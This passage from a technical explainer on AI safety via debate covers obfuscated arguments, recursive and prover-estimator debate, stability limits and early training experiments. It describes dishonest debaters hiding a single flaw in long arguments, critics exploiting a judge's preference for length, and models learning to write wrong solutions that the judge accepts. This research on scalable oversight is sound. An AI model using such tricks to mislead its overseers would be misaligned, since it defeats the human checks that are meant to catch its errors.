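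Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough. Shared misconceptions make this harder, because they affect every question of the same kind. If eight of the twenty studies in the caffeine review used intention-to-treat analysis, and most raters mistakenly think this is a flaw, then 40% of the majority answers about flaws are wrong. Asking more people would not help, and rephrasing the question would help only if the new wording cleared up the misunderstanding.

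## Why every step must be written out, and why recursion fails

The 2023 protocol also requires A to carry out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge, even if A has a much faster way to reach the answer. This requirement would remain even if people always agreed and were never wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as a main limitation of their results.

Suppose A has seen enough datasets to recognise fabricated results at a glance, and it wants to drop study 14 from the caffeine review because the results look fabricated. A rater can't check that judgement directly, so A would have to replace it with an argument the rater can follow, perhaps a thousand comparisons between the study's figures and those of other trials. In a software example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), an AI system that writes code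 would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

In theory, the human version of an argument can't be exponentially longer than the AI's, because human judgement is itself a computation, and under the extended Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the polynomial could be n^100. A shortcut of ten steps could then correspond to 10^100 steps that people can judge, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Smaller gaps are also a problem. A model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while a full justification would be about as long as the data.

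### A second oracle for what the debaters know

The blog post adds a second oracle to the 2023 model to describe this gap. The first oracle, H, still represents human judgement. The second, D, represents what the debaters can work out by their own methods. Each oracle can now answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

D can answer every question that H can, and more. The model also assumes that any answer from D can be broken down into steps that people can judge, and that the work this takes depends on the length of the question. In the caffeine review, D might answer "yes" when asked whether study 14's data are fabricated, while H answers "I don't know". D's answer breaks down into the thousand comparisons.

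Suppose M takes T steps when it can query D, and each of D's answers breaks down into T human-judgeable steps. Writing everything out takes T² steps. A recursive debate tries to avoid this by breaking down only the answer in dispute:

1. A writes out the T steps of M, including D's answers.
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. If that step is an answer from D, A breaks it down into T human-judgeable steps.
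4. B points to one of these steps.
5. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

A writes about 2T steps in total. If T is 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million. The reduction is larger if the debaters' knowledge has several levels, each of which breaks down into the one below. With k levels, A writes about kT steps instead of T^k, so three levels take 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

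This works as long as D can answer every question that comes up. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step in its first transcript must be false, and B can find it by querying D. B can then find a false step in the breakdown by working through those T steps itself.

But A can also fill its transcript with questions to which D answers "I don't know", answer each one "yes" or "no", and get exactly one wrong without knowing which. B may be certain that A's conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong. To find out, B would have to break down all T answers, which brings the total work back to T².

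Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. If B picks one of the T steps at random, it finds the false one with probability 1/T. When A splits each claim into q subclaims over d levels, the probability falls to 1/q^d. With ten subclaims and six levels, B would find the false claim in about one debate in a million, which is far too rare to train on.

### A number with two secret factors

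Factoring is the usual example. Suppose a number x is the product of two large secret primes, but A claims that x is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so A divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into q intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these q claims is false.

Both debaters can easily tell that x isn't prime. If x were an odd prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x would leave a remainder of 1. For x = 8,051, the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't give its factors, 83 and 97. The Miller–Rabin test, which is based on the same idea, quickly identifies composite numbers with hundreds of digits, also without finding a factor.

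For 8,051, B can find the false interval by trying every number up to 89. For a number with hundreds of digits, finding the false interval means finding a factor, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

RSA-2048, a number published as a factoring challenge, has 2,048 binary digits, so its smaller factor is below 2^1024. If A splits the range in half in each round, the debate takes about 1,024 rounds to reach a single number. A computer could easily play that many rounds. But if B guesses which half to pursue each time, its chance of reaching the factor is about 1 in 10^308.

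B could present its own argument, a proof that the primality test is correct. A could then reply that a step in the proof must be wrong, though it can't tell which, and B can say only the same about A's intervals. Every step the judge checks in B's proof is correct, but so is almost every step in A's argument.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), don't think this trick would fool a judge. B could explain that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake is good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the claims about the intervals. They use the example only because it is simple.

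The 2023 protocol also handles this question easily if M is the primality test, because A doesn't choose M and so can't switch to an argument about intervals. Obfuscation becomes possible when A chooses how to split the question and the debaters can't feasibly work through every part.

### Nothing for the judge to sample

Against an obfuscated argument, B has no good moment to abort, and sampling human answers can't settle the dispute.

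Suppose A chooses 1,000 intervals that are each equally likely to contain the factor. B's honest estimate is that any given interval has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, while A claims 100%. B therefore disagrees slightly with every claim and has no reason to single one out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes B's best option as random guessing.

If B does pick an interval, the judge can't get a useful answer about it, because people can't tell whether a range of 300-digit numbers contains a factor of x. H therefore answers "I don't know". People can judge only the simplest claims, such as whether one particular number divides x. By the time the debate reaches such a claim, A is almost certainly right about it.

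Asking more raters wouldn't help, because every rater who does the division correctly gets the same answer. The 0.1% chance of a factor reflects the debaters' uncertainty, which polling more people about the same claim can't reduce.

As in the contract with 100 checks, all 1,000 claims have to be true, a rule that Li and colleagues call a classic debate strategy. Breaking down every claim would expose the lie, but a debate that doesn't do this can miss it and reach a different verdict from the full computation. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat obfuscated arguments as the main threat to their safety case's claim that debate reproduces M.

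### Experiments with human debaters

Irving and others had worried that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Experiments with people in 2019 and 2020 showed that a dishonest debater could deliberately create this situation in ordinary language.

The work began at OpenAI, where people who understood a question well stood in for powerful AI systems. In the set-up that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, in front of a judge without their expertise. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the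 debate.

Free-form debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments. The team therefore made debaters break their arguments into short claims and devoted each new round to one disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. In a debate about a melting iceberg, they could count the air trapped inside as part of "the iceberg" or not, depending on which claim was under attack. The team responded with cross-examination, which the 2023 protocol later used for its coin flips. An opponent could ask an earlier copy of the debater what a phrase meant, and that copy wouldn't know which answer would be convenient later. Since people can't be copied, the team suggested questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

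These changes didn't help when an argument was too long or confusing for either debater to find the flaw. In one debate, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed. The honest side had good reason to think the conclusion was wrong, because it would make a perpetual motion machine possible in the absence of friction. But Barnes couldn't find the mistake in the Bernoulli argument.

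By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they had studied. In their method, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and defends both assertions the same way. After enough rounds, the debater has either arrived at a true claim or made so many convenient false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

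They also give a version in formal logic, which is easier to follow in a slightly simplified form. To defend a claim C, choose an unrelated statement R that has an even chance of being true, and assert two things:

- R implies C.
- If R implies C, then C is true.

If C is true, both assertions are true. If C is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if R is true, and the second if R is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether R is true can't tell which one to attack. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and if C is false, only one of them is false.

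A judge can't just distrust long arguments in which every step has to be right, because honest arguments often look the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of its structure filled in. Where the arguments reached claims simple enough to judge, the largest disagreement was between about 100% and 96%. The honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% confident, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. A judge whose answers vary even slightly from day to day would find that requirement even harder to meet.

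These findings come from worked examples, with no figures for how often the trick succeeded. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. But the experiments didn't need to show that the trick is common, because training rewards whatever wins, so a debater may learn a trick that people found in a few months. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues also take the experiments as a sign that training is likely to lead to obfuscation in some settings.

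Obfuscation may be less of a problem for some tasks. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter considered requests to find the best example of something. A might present the best answer it has found, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one. If B had more computing time, it could find the better answer and win. Extra time helps little in factoring, where a search usually finds nothing until it finds a factor.

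Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument has to be either short enough to search or robust enough that it could be wrong only if it had many flaws. They expected many important decisions to have no such argument supporting them. Long experience often justifies experts in being 90% confident, even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

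One reader suggested that both debaters first write out their complete arguments in language the judge can understand, so that each can quote and attack the other's text. The reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write down. The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscated arguments because it accepts the same restriction.

### Test questions with a hidden answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to keep recursion, in which B makes A prove it can answer the kind of question A's argument relies on.

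In the factoring example, B chooses two large primes and multiplies them. It then asks a fresh copy of A, which hasn't seen the debate, whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. B knows the answer because it chose the primes. This hidden knowledge is called a trapdoor. If the copy gets the question wrong, B can continue the debate on that question and win, since it can follow the factor into smaller and smaller intervals. If the copy gets it right, B has to attack a step in A's original transcript. A debater that could find factors would pass the test, and one that was bluffing would usually fail.

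The method works only if B can create hard questions to which it knows the answers, and A can't tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. If B chose its primes in a slightly unusual way, A's copy might recognise the test and admit that it doesn't know, while A kept bluffing in the real debate.

For some problems, B can't meet the first requirement. A cryptographic hash function turns a string into a short code so unpredictably that nobody can feasibly find a string with a given code. Suppose the problem is to find, for a given string x, a string w such that the two together produce a code of all zeros. B would need one such pair to set a test question with a known answer, but it can't feasibly find any.

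The test becomes possible if each question also specifies which code to produce. B can then pick x and w at random, compute their code and ask for a string that produces it. The question looks like any other, but B already has an answer. This works only when B can choose the target after choosing the solution, which isn't possible in many problems.

B could create the freedom by reversing questions. B would pick a possible solution at random and check whether it works. If it doesn't, B would ask for a solution that fails the check. But reversing an easy question can make it very hard. For example, a computer can quickly find a route of at most a given number of links through a network. Finding a route that exceeds that number without visiting any point twice is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for it. An honest A that could answer every question in the actual debate might therefore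 fail such a test.

A reader raised the simpler objection that A's copy could always answer "I don't know". That answer would count against A only if the test question were no harder than the questions in A's argument. The reply was that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully, but that a different protocol with better properties was coming. In that protocol, prover-estimator debate, B states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one.

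## Prover-estimator debate: the opponent states the probabilities

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, A stated the probabilities and B chose which one to dispute. Prover-estimator debate swaps these roles. A, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. B, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, and A then chooses which subclaim to debate next.

The probabilities also have a different meaning. When A reported 0.75 for study 14 in the caffeine review, the figure described how raters' opinions were split. The new model goes back to an oracle with fixed answers, so every claim is either true or false, and a probability of 0.75 from B describes B's own uncertainty about which it is.

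Brown-Cohen and Irving published the protocol in June 2025. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in its definition of stability and revised the rules.

### The rules

Everyone first agrees on the number of levels d, the number of subclaims q in each split, and a rule for combining answers, such as "a claim is true if at least three of its four subclaims are true". They also set a stability limit ρ, which caps how much larger the doubt about a parent claim can be than a small doubt about each of its subclaims. The reward ratio r is 1/ρ.

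The debate opens with three moves:

1. A answers the original question with yes or no.
2. B states the probability that the right answer is yes.
3. A trusted source of randomness draws a yes or a no at B's odds. A earns r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.

Rounds d, d − 1 and so on down to 1 then follow the same pattern:

1. A says whether B's latest estimate for the current claim is too low, right or too high. These options count as a = 1, 0 and −1.
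2. A splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. B gives a probability to every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The source of randomness draws one combination at those odds, and the agreed rule turns it into an answer for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
5. In round k, A earns r^k · a · (that answer − B's estimate for the claim).
6. A picks one subclaim for the next round. B's estimate for it is the total probability of all the combinations in which it is true.

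In round 0, the current claim is simple enough for a person to check. A again says whether B's estimate is too low, right or too high, and earns a · (the person's answer − B's estimate). A copy of A that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence the person reads, so A can't tailor the evidence to the argument. B loses whatever A earns. The printed rules leave the opening reward out of the final payoff, but the proof includes it.

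Step 5 checks whether B is consistent, which doesn't require knowing the truth. Suppose B gives a claim a 20% chance, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 90%. If A has said that 20% was too low, it earns r^k times 0.7 on average. A has to commit to a direction before it sees the new estimates, so it can gain only by predicting how B's estimates will change.

B has to describe whole combinations of subclaims because their separate probabilities don't determine how likely the parent claim is. If two subclaims each have a 50% chance of being true, both could be true half the time, or never.

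### Two levels of evidence about study 14

Suppose A correctly claims that someone fabricated the data in study 14. It offers four lines of evidence, such as exam scores whose last digits are too regular, and the claim needs at least three of them to hold up. Each line rests on four comparisons that a person can check, and it also needs at least three of them to hold up. All 16 comparisons do hold up.

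A claim here fails only if two of its subclaims fail, so a doubt of e about each subclaim leads to a doubt of at most 2e about the claim, and so ρ = 2 and r = 1/2. There are two levels of splitting, so d = 2.

An honest B that knows the answers gives every claim a probability of 1. A then earns 1/8 from the opening draw and nothing afterwards.

A dishonest B might open with an estimate of 0.2. To stay consistent, B says there is an 80% chance that exactly two lines of evidence fail, with every pair equally likely. Each line then has a 60% chance of holding up. When A picks one of them, B does the same again, giving a 40% chance that two of that line's comparisons fail. Each comparison then has an 80% chance of holding up. Each time, A says that B's estimate is too low.

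| Stage | Weight | B's estimate | Probability it is compared with | A's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/8 | 0.2 | – | 0.025 |
| Round 2, the fabrication claim | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Round 1, one line of evidence | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Round 0, one comparison | 1 | 0.8 | 1 (the person says yes) | 0.2 |

Averaged over the random draws, A earns 0.225 in total, 0.1 more than against an honest B. In round 2, for instance, the draw makes the claim true one time in five, in which case A gains 0.2, and false four times in five, in which case A loses 0.05.

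B can't reduce A's reward by abandoning the lie earlier. If B admits in round 2 that all four lines of evidence hold up, A earns 1/4 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.2. If B waits until round 1, A earns 1/2 · (1 − 0.6), which is also 0.2. The two amounts are equal because the lie shrinks by half at each level while the weight of the reward doubles.

### Theorem 6.1

The main theorem covers questions whose right answer, whether yes or no, has a full written argument in which a person could check every step. Questions come from a fixed distribution, and V is A's total payoff in a debate.

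- Completeness: suppose some available strategy for A answers the question and every subclaim correctly for all but a fraction γ of questions, and its splits stay within the stability limit ρ for all but a fraction γ. Then A has a strategy such that, for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, its average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does.
- Soundness: for every strategy of A, there is a strategy for B that keeps A's average payoff over all questions to at most P[A's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η. B needs a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), where n is the length of a question, and each gate may consult a copy of A.

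In the example, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 0.125. If A is right about only 70% of questions, B can limit A's payoff to 0.0875 plus η. Honesty therefore gives A a higher payoff as long as η is less than 0.0375, the difference between 0.125 and 0.0875.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If A's argument is unstable, B can still stop A from gaining by lying, but an honest A may lose too. Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, doubted in a comment on the 2025 post that the result should change many minds about the problem. A judge can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, so Barnes had always thought the hard part was completeness, which requires accepting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes thought the protocol did not do this for the original examples.

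### Estimates that A cannot tell from the truth

Suppose A defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, B must guess which one is false, and guesses wrong nine times in ten.

In the new protocol, B says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with an opening estimate of 0 for the whole claim, so A earns nothing from the opening draw or the consistency check. A then picks a subclaim, for which B's estimate is 0.9. If a person could settle it at once, A could say that 0.9 is too low. A would then earn 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. If A instead splits the subclaim into ten more, B gives each of those a 1% chance of being false, and A's average is still zero.

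B only needed estimates that A could not gain from, so it did not have to find the false subclaim. Dwork, Kim and colleagues formalized this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). They asked what it could mean to give one patient a 70% chance of surviving five years when that patient will either survive or not. In their example, nature fixes the outcome as 1 for half of all people and 0 for the rest, but no efficient observer can tell who is in which half. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then as good as any feasible prediction, because such an observer could not distinguish the fixed outcomes from a fair coin toss for each person.

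Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same standard to B. Let x be everything B sees in a round, h(x) its distribution over the subclaims' answers and z one set of answers. B's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if every test f in a chosen class satisfies

|average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z true − average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from h(x)| < δ

The class includes every test that A could run by consulting its own strategy a few times. One such test computes which subclaim A would pick, whether A would say the estimate is too high or too low, and how much A would gain as a result. If A could gain more than δ this way on average, the test would distinguish B's estimates from the truth, which the definition rules out. In each round, A can therefore gain at most δ from the consistency check and another δ from its choice of subclaim. Adding these bounds over the debate gives η.

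To show that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a B that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some test distinguishes these estimates from the truth, they shift the estimates slightly in the direction of that test, and repeat until no such test remains. This is online gradient descent, and its known error bounds imply that the process stops after at most O(2^q/δ²) corrections. The resulting circuit applies the corrections in order, so it is fairly small.

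Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential computation to find. The proof shows that a good B of limited size exists, so training has to find it some other way.

### What if A knows where the flaw is?

A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if A knows which subclaim is false and B does not. Suppose A defends a false claim with two subclaims, one of them false, and B gives each a 0.5 probability of being true. A picks the true one, says that 0.5 is too low, and earns 0.5 every time. In a one-level debate with ρ = 2, an honest A earns only 0.25.

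The theorem avoids this by letting B consult A's strategy. If A always picks true subclaims, A's choice is evidence, so B can ask a copy of A which subclaim it would pick and raise its estimate for that one. Irving replied to the commenter that some rule of the form "B knows what A knows" is essential. Irving thought A should be unable to hide a flaw if B is a similar model and can also see A's reasoning or context, but expected a much stronger or very different A to find arguments that B could not defend against.

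### Why honesty pays for A

The completeness proof covers the opposite case, where A is right and B may lie. An honest A knows the right answer to every claim, always says that B's estimate should move toward that answer, and picks the subclaim on which B's estimate is furthest off.

Let e_(d+1) be the error in B's opening estimate and e_k the largest error in its estimates for the subclaims of round k. Compared with telling the truth, lying changes B's average payoff in three ways:

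- The opening draw gains B exactly r^(d+1) · e_(d+1).
- Round k gains B at most r^k · (ρ · e_k − e_(k+1)). The first term is the most doubt that B's new estimates can create about the current claim under the stability limit. The second is the doubt that B has already expressed about it.
- The human check costs B exactly e_1, the error in its estimate for the claim the person checks.

Since r is 1/ρ, the product r^k · ρ equals r^(k−1). The gains from rounds 1 to d then add up to at most

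(e_1 − r · e_2) + (r · e_2 − r² · e_3) + … + (r^(d−1) · e_d − r^d · e_(d+1)) = e_1 − r^d · e_(d+1)

Everything in the middle cancels. The human check takes away the remaining e_1, so B's total gain from lying is at most

r^(d+1) · e_(d+1) − r^d · e_(d+1)

This is negative whenever ρ is above 1 and B's opening estimate is wrong. In the example it equals (1/8 − 1/4) · 0.8 = −0.1, which matches the table. In the printed proof, this sum starts with +ε_0 where it should start with −ε_1, but the final line is correct.

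### A noisy person at the last step

The cancellation relies on a person answering the final question correctly. The 2023 stochastic oracle model does not assume this. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much damage the oracle's noise would do here.

In a version of the example where each comparison splits raters 75 to 25 and the majority is right, B opens by giving the true fabrication claim a probability of 0. It then says that exactly two of the four lines of evidence fail, so each has a 50% chance of holding up. In the next round, it says there is a 50% chance that two comparisons fail, so each has a 75% chance of holding up. These estimates are consistent, and the last one matches how often a randomly chosen rater will say yes. A therefore earns nothing on average, whether it claims the estimate is too high or too low. If A had wrongly answered "no" at the start,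 it would have earned 0.125.

Asking several raters would fix most of this. If eleven people vote on the final comparison, the majority is wrong only 3.4% of the time. That error can double at each of the two levels, so B can still give the true claim a probability as low as about 86% without being inconsistent. With more levels or a higher ρ, the final vote would need to be more reliable.

The remedy takes much less work than the 2023 test because it only has to find the majority's view, not the exact split. Like any majority vote, it works poorly when most people are wrong or opinion is almost evenly split.

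### The price of B's estimates

B's circuit grows with 2^(3q) because B has to give a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. 2^(3q) is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion billion for twenty, one for each study in the caffeine review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant.

Precision takes more computation as debates get deeper. The reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), and η has to be a small fraction of that, say ε/ρ^(d+1). Since the circuit's size depends on 1/η², it contains a factor of ρ^(2d+2). Each extra level thus multiplies the circuit's size by about ρ², while the complete tree of subclaims grows by a factor of q. By this bound, B saves work over checking the whole tree only if ρ² is below q, and then only for deep trees. In the study 14 example, ρ² and q are both 4, so B would save nothing at any depth.

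These figures are upper limits on what a good B needs, and a trained model might need far less. A language model doesn't have to write out 2^q numbers to assign sensible probabilities to twenty related claims, but the theorem doesn't show that it would assign them.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Suppose A answers "yes" to a hundred questions that look alike to both debaters, and ninety answers are right. B can give each answer a probability of 0.9. If A calls every later estimate right, it earns 90% of the opening reward on all hundred questions, including the ten it got wrong. A's average payoff reflects its 90% accuracy, but the individual payoffs don't show which answers were wrong.

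In theory, that is enough for training. Suppose A commits to a strategy first, B then responds nearly as well as it can, and A has no appreciably better strategy. By Theorem 6.2, A is then right with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that unstable splits and splits A can't answer correctly each occur on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ε = 0.01 in the example, A is right more than 95% of the time if each kind of split occurs on no more than about one question in 800.

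Game theorists call such an outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. It suits this protocol because an honest A does well against any B, whereas a good B has to be built for a particular A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating B several times for each update to A. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness because they expect training to be more stable and tractable when each side has one honest strategy that works against every opponent.

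### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models on the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. A and B started as separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge, checking each final subclaim several times and going with the majority.

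Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. Guan and Hou trained B in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer of 0 or 1. They updated A by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

Neither model learned much. B's accuracy stayed around 60%, and A's average reward was mostly negative. A barely changed during training, so Guan and Hou say a frozen model would probably have behaved much the same. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, A's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. B gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the passage.

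Guan and Hou attribute the failure to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium and still give a model no gradient that leads there. In their account, incoherent subclaims make the judge's answers noisy, the noise spoils B's training, and an uninformative B gives A nothing to learn from. They consider the failure structural rather than a result of scale.

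The experiment can't establish that. A received at most 20 updates in the main run, and Guan and Hou list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the lack of learning. They write in their summary that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but A hardly changed during training, so it can't have learned to do this.

The game Guan and Hou used for training also differs from the one in the theorem. B learned directly from the judge's answers to the subclaims, whereas in the protocol a person checks only the last subclaim and B's payoff is the negative of A's. A earned part of its reward for arguments that led to correct final answers, so the judge's labels provided some of the incentive that the game is supposed to provide. Guan and Hou published their paper a month before the July 2026 revision, so they worked from the earlier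 version of the theory.

The main limitation, which Guan and Hou acknowledge, is that they built no debates with hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether B can withstand an obfuscated argument. It does show that small models lack skills the theorem assumes. A has to split a claim into relevant parts whose answers it knows, and B has to have some idea which parts are doubtful. Guan and Hou suggest training B to make good estimates on a fixed set of sensible subclaims before the two models compete.

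### Existence and learning

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives better support for their general worry. It points out that a winning honest strategy may exist even if the debaters can't find it. In its model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. They see one verdict per debate and are never shown the right answer. For some problems of this kind, two debaters who cooperate can learn the right answers with only a constant number of mistakes, while two who compete never learn them.

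Lechner and colleagues also find that judging errors can multiply the debaters' mistakes. For some problems, debaters that would make m mistakes in total with a perfect judge make on the order of m times k mistakes if the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each answer, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. The judge in Lechner and colleagues' model gives a yes-or-no verdict on a whole debate rather than a graded reward in each round, so the results don't apply directly to prover-estimator debate, but they show why a theorem about equilibria doesn't settle the training question.

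Larger models can learn from a simpler kind of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged the debate. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the share of votes for the solution became the reward.

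Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones stayed about the same, and the model remained accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by another group in which the critic learned to exploit the judge.

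This game has no subclaims, probabilities or recursion, so its success doesn't show that prover-estimator debate would work. It does make reinforcement learning as such a less likely explanation for Guan and Hou's result. The game also needed careful balancing. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length, until Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. An estimator that states only probabilities can't win by writing more, but A still writes the subclaims and supplies the evidence that the judge reads at the end.

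## How far errors may grow between levels of a recursive debate

In prover-estimator debate, B can hide a large doubt about a true claim by spreading small doubts over its subclaims. The stability limit ρ restricts this in roughly the way K restricts the effect of small errors in the 2023 protocol. The first published definition of ρ was wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the corrected definition in the July 2026 version of their paper. Let z be the true answers to a claim's q subclaims and z′ a set of answers drawn at B's odds. M_D is the agreed rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. The argument is ρ-stable at that claim if, for every e above 0 and every distribution of z′,

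P[z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ] ≤ e for every subclaim i implies P[M_D(z′) ≠ M_D(z)] ≤ ρ · e

B's errors may be correlated in any way at all, and the limit must hold at every claim that A's splits might lead to.

If every claim at the bottom of the tree is in doubt by at most e, claims one level up are in doubt by at most ρ times e, and claims d levels up by at most ρ^d times e. With ρ = 4, a doubt of 1% can grow to 4%, then 16%, then 64%. A fourth level would take the limit past 100%, so B could deny the top claim outright while doubting each bottom claim by less than 1%.

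### A majority of studies, and a rule that needs everything

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that more than half do. The claim is false only if at least ten of the forty are wrong. B can say there is a 4% chance that ten of them, picked at random, are wrong, and that otherwise all forty are right. This gives each of the forty a 1% chance of being wrong and the claim a 4% chance of being false. No other pattern of errors gives a larger ratio between the two, so ρ is 4, the value Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for a two-thirds majority.

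Now suppose the claim requires all q subclaims to be true, and they are. B can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. B then gives each subclaim only a 1/q chance of being false but says the claim is certainly false, so ρ = q. For example, B can reject a 100-clause contract while giving every clause a 99% chance of being sound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, compared with q^d if B picks subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate. With 60 subclaims per claim and three levels, ρ^d is 64 for the two-thirds majority and 216,000 for the rule that needs every subclaim, which is as many debates as there are claims at the bottom of the tree.

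The rule is this fragile only when the claim is true. If the contract has a bad clause, the right answer is "no", and B can turn it into "yes" only by vouching for that clause. ρ is then 1, and the argument for rejecting the contract is stable, provided A knows which clause is bad.

### How easily an answer flips

Complexity theorists already called this quantity fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that changing all their answers together would change the answer to the claim. In the drug example, any ten of the forty favourable studies form a sensitive block, while each clause of a sound contract is a sensitive block by itself.

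Each sensitive block is given a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this limit. It is high when there are many small blocks that barely overlap, because there are then many separate ways to flip the answer.

This number equals the smallest possible ρ. If the probability B gives to each block being wrong is the block's weight times a small e, then no subclaim is in doubt by more than e, and the claim is in doubt by e times the total weight. So ρ cannot be smaller than this number. Conversely, if B's estimates leave each subclaim in doubt by at most e, the sets of errors that flip the claim are sensitive blocks, and dividing their probabilities by e gives weights that respect the limits. The claim is therefore in doubt by at most e times this number, so ρ need not be larger.

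The robust computations of Chen and colleagues are a special case. Their output stays the same when a fraction ε of the human answers is changed, and Li and colleagues show that the sensitivity of such computations is at most on the order of 1/ε. Low sensitivity, like a small K, doesn't imply robustness.

### The error in the 2025 version

In the June 2025 version of the protocol, B gave its estimates one after another, each conditional on the answers to the earlier subclaims. Under the old definition, an argument was stable if errors of at most ε in these estimates changed the implied estimate for the main claim by at most ρε, with ρ below 1. Doubt therefore had to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of a B that believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should then believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

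The main theorem doesn't hold with this definition. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the fix, which is to replace each subclaim's conditional probability with its marginal probability, meaning its probability without conditioning on the other answers.

An example found in neither version shows one way the old rules go wrong. It reuses the obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold and exactly one of which is false. As before, B opens with an estimate of 0 and says each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one. The source of randomness then draws the ten answers in order, using B's probabilities.

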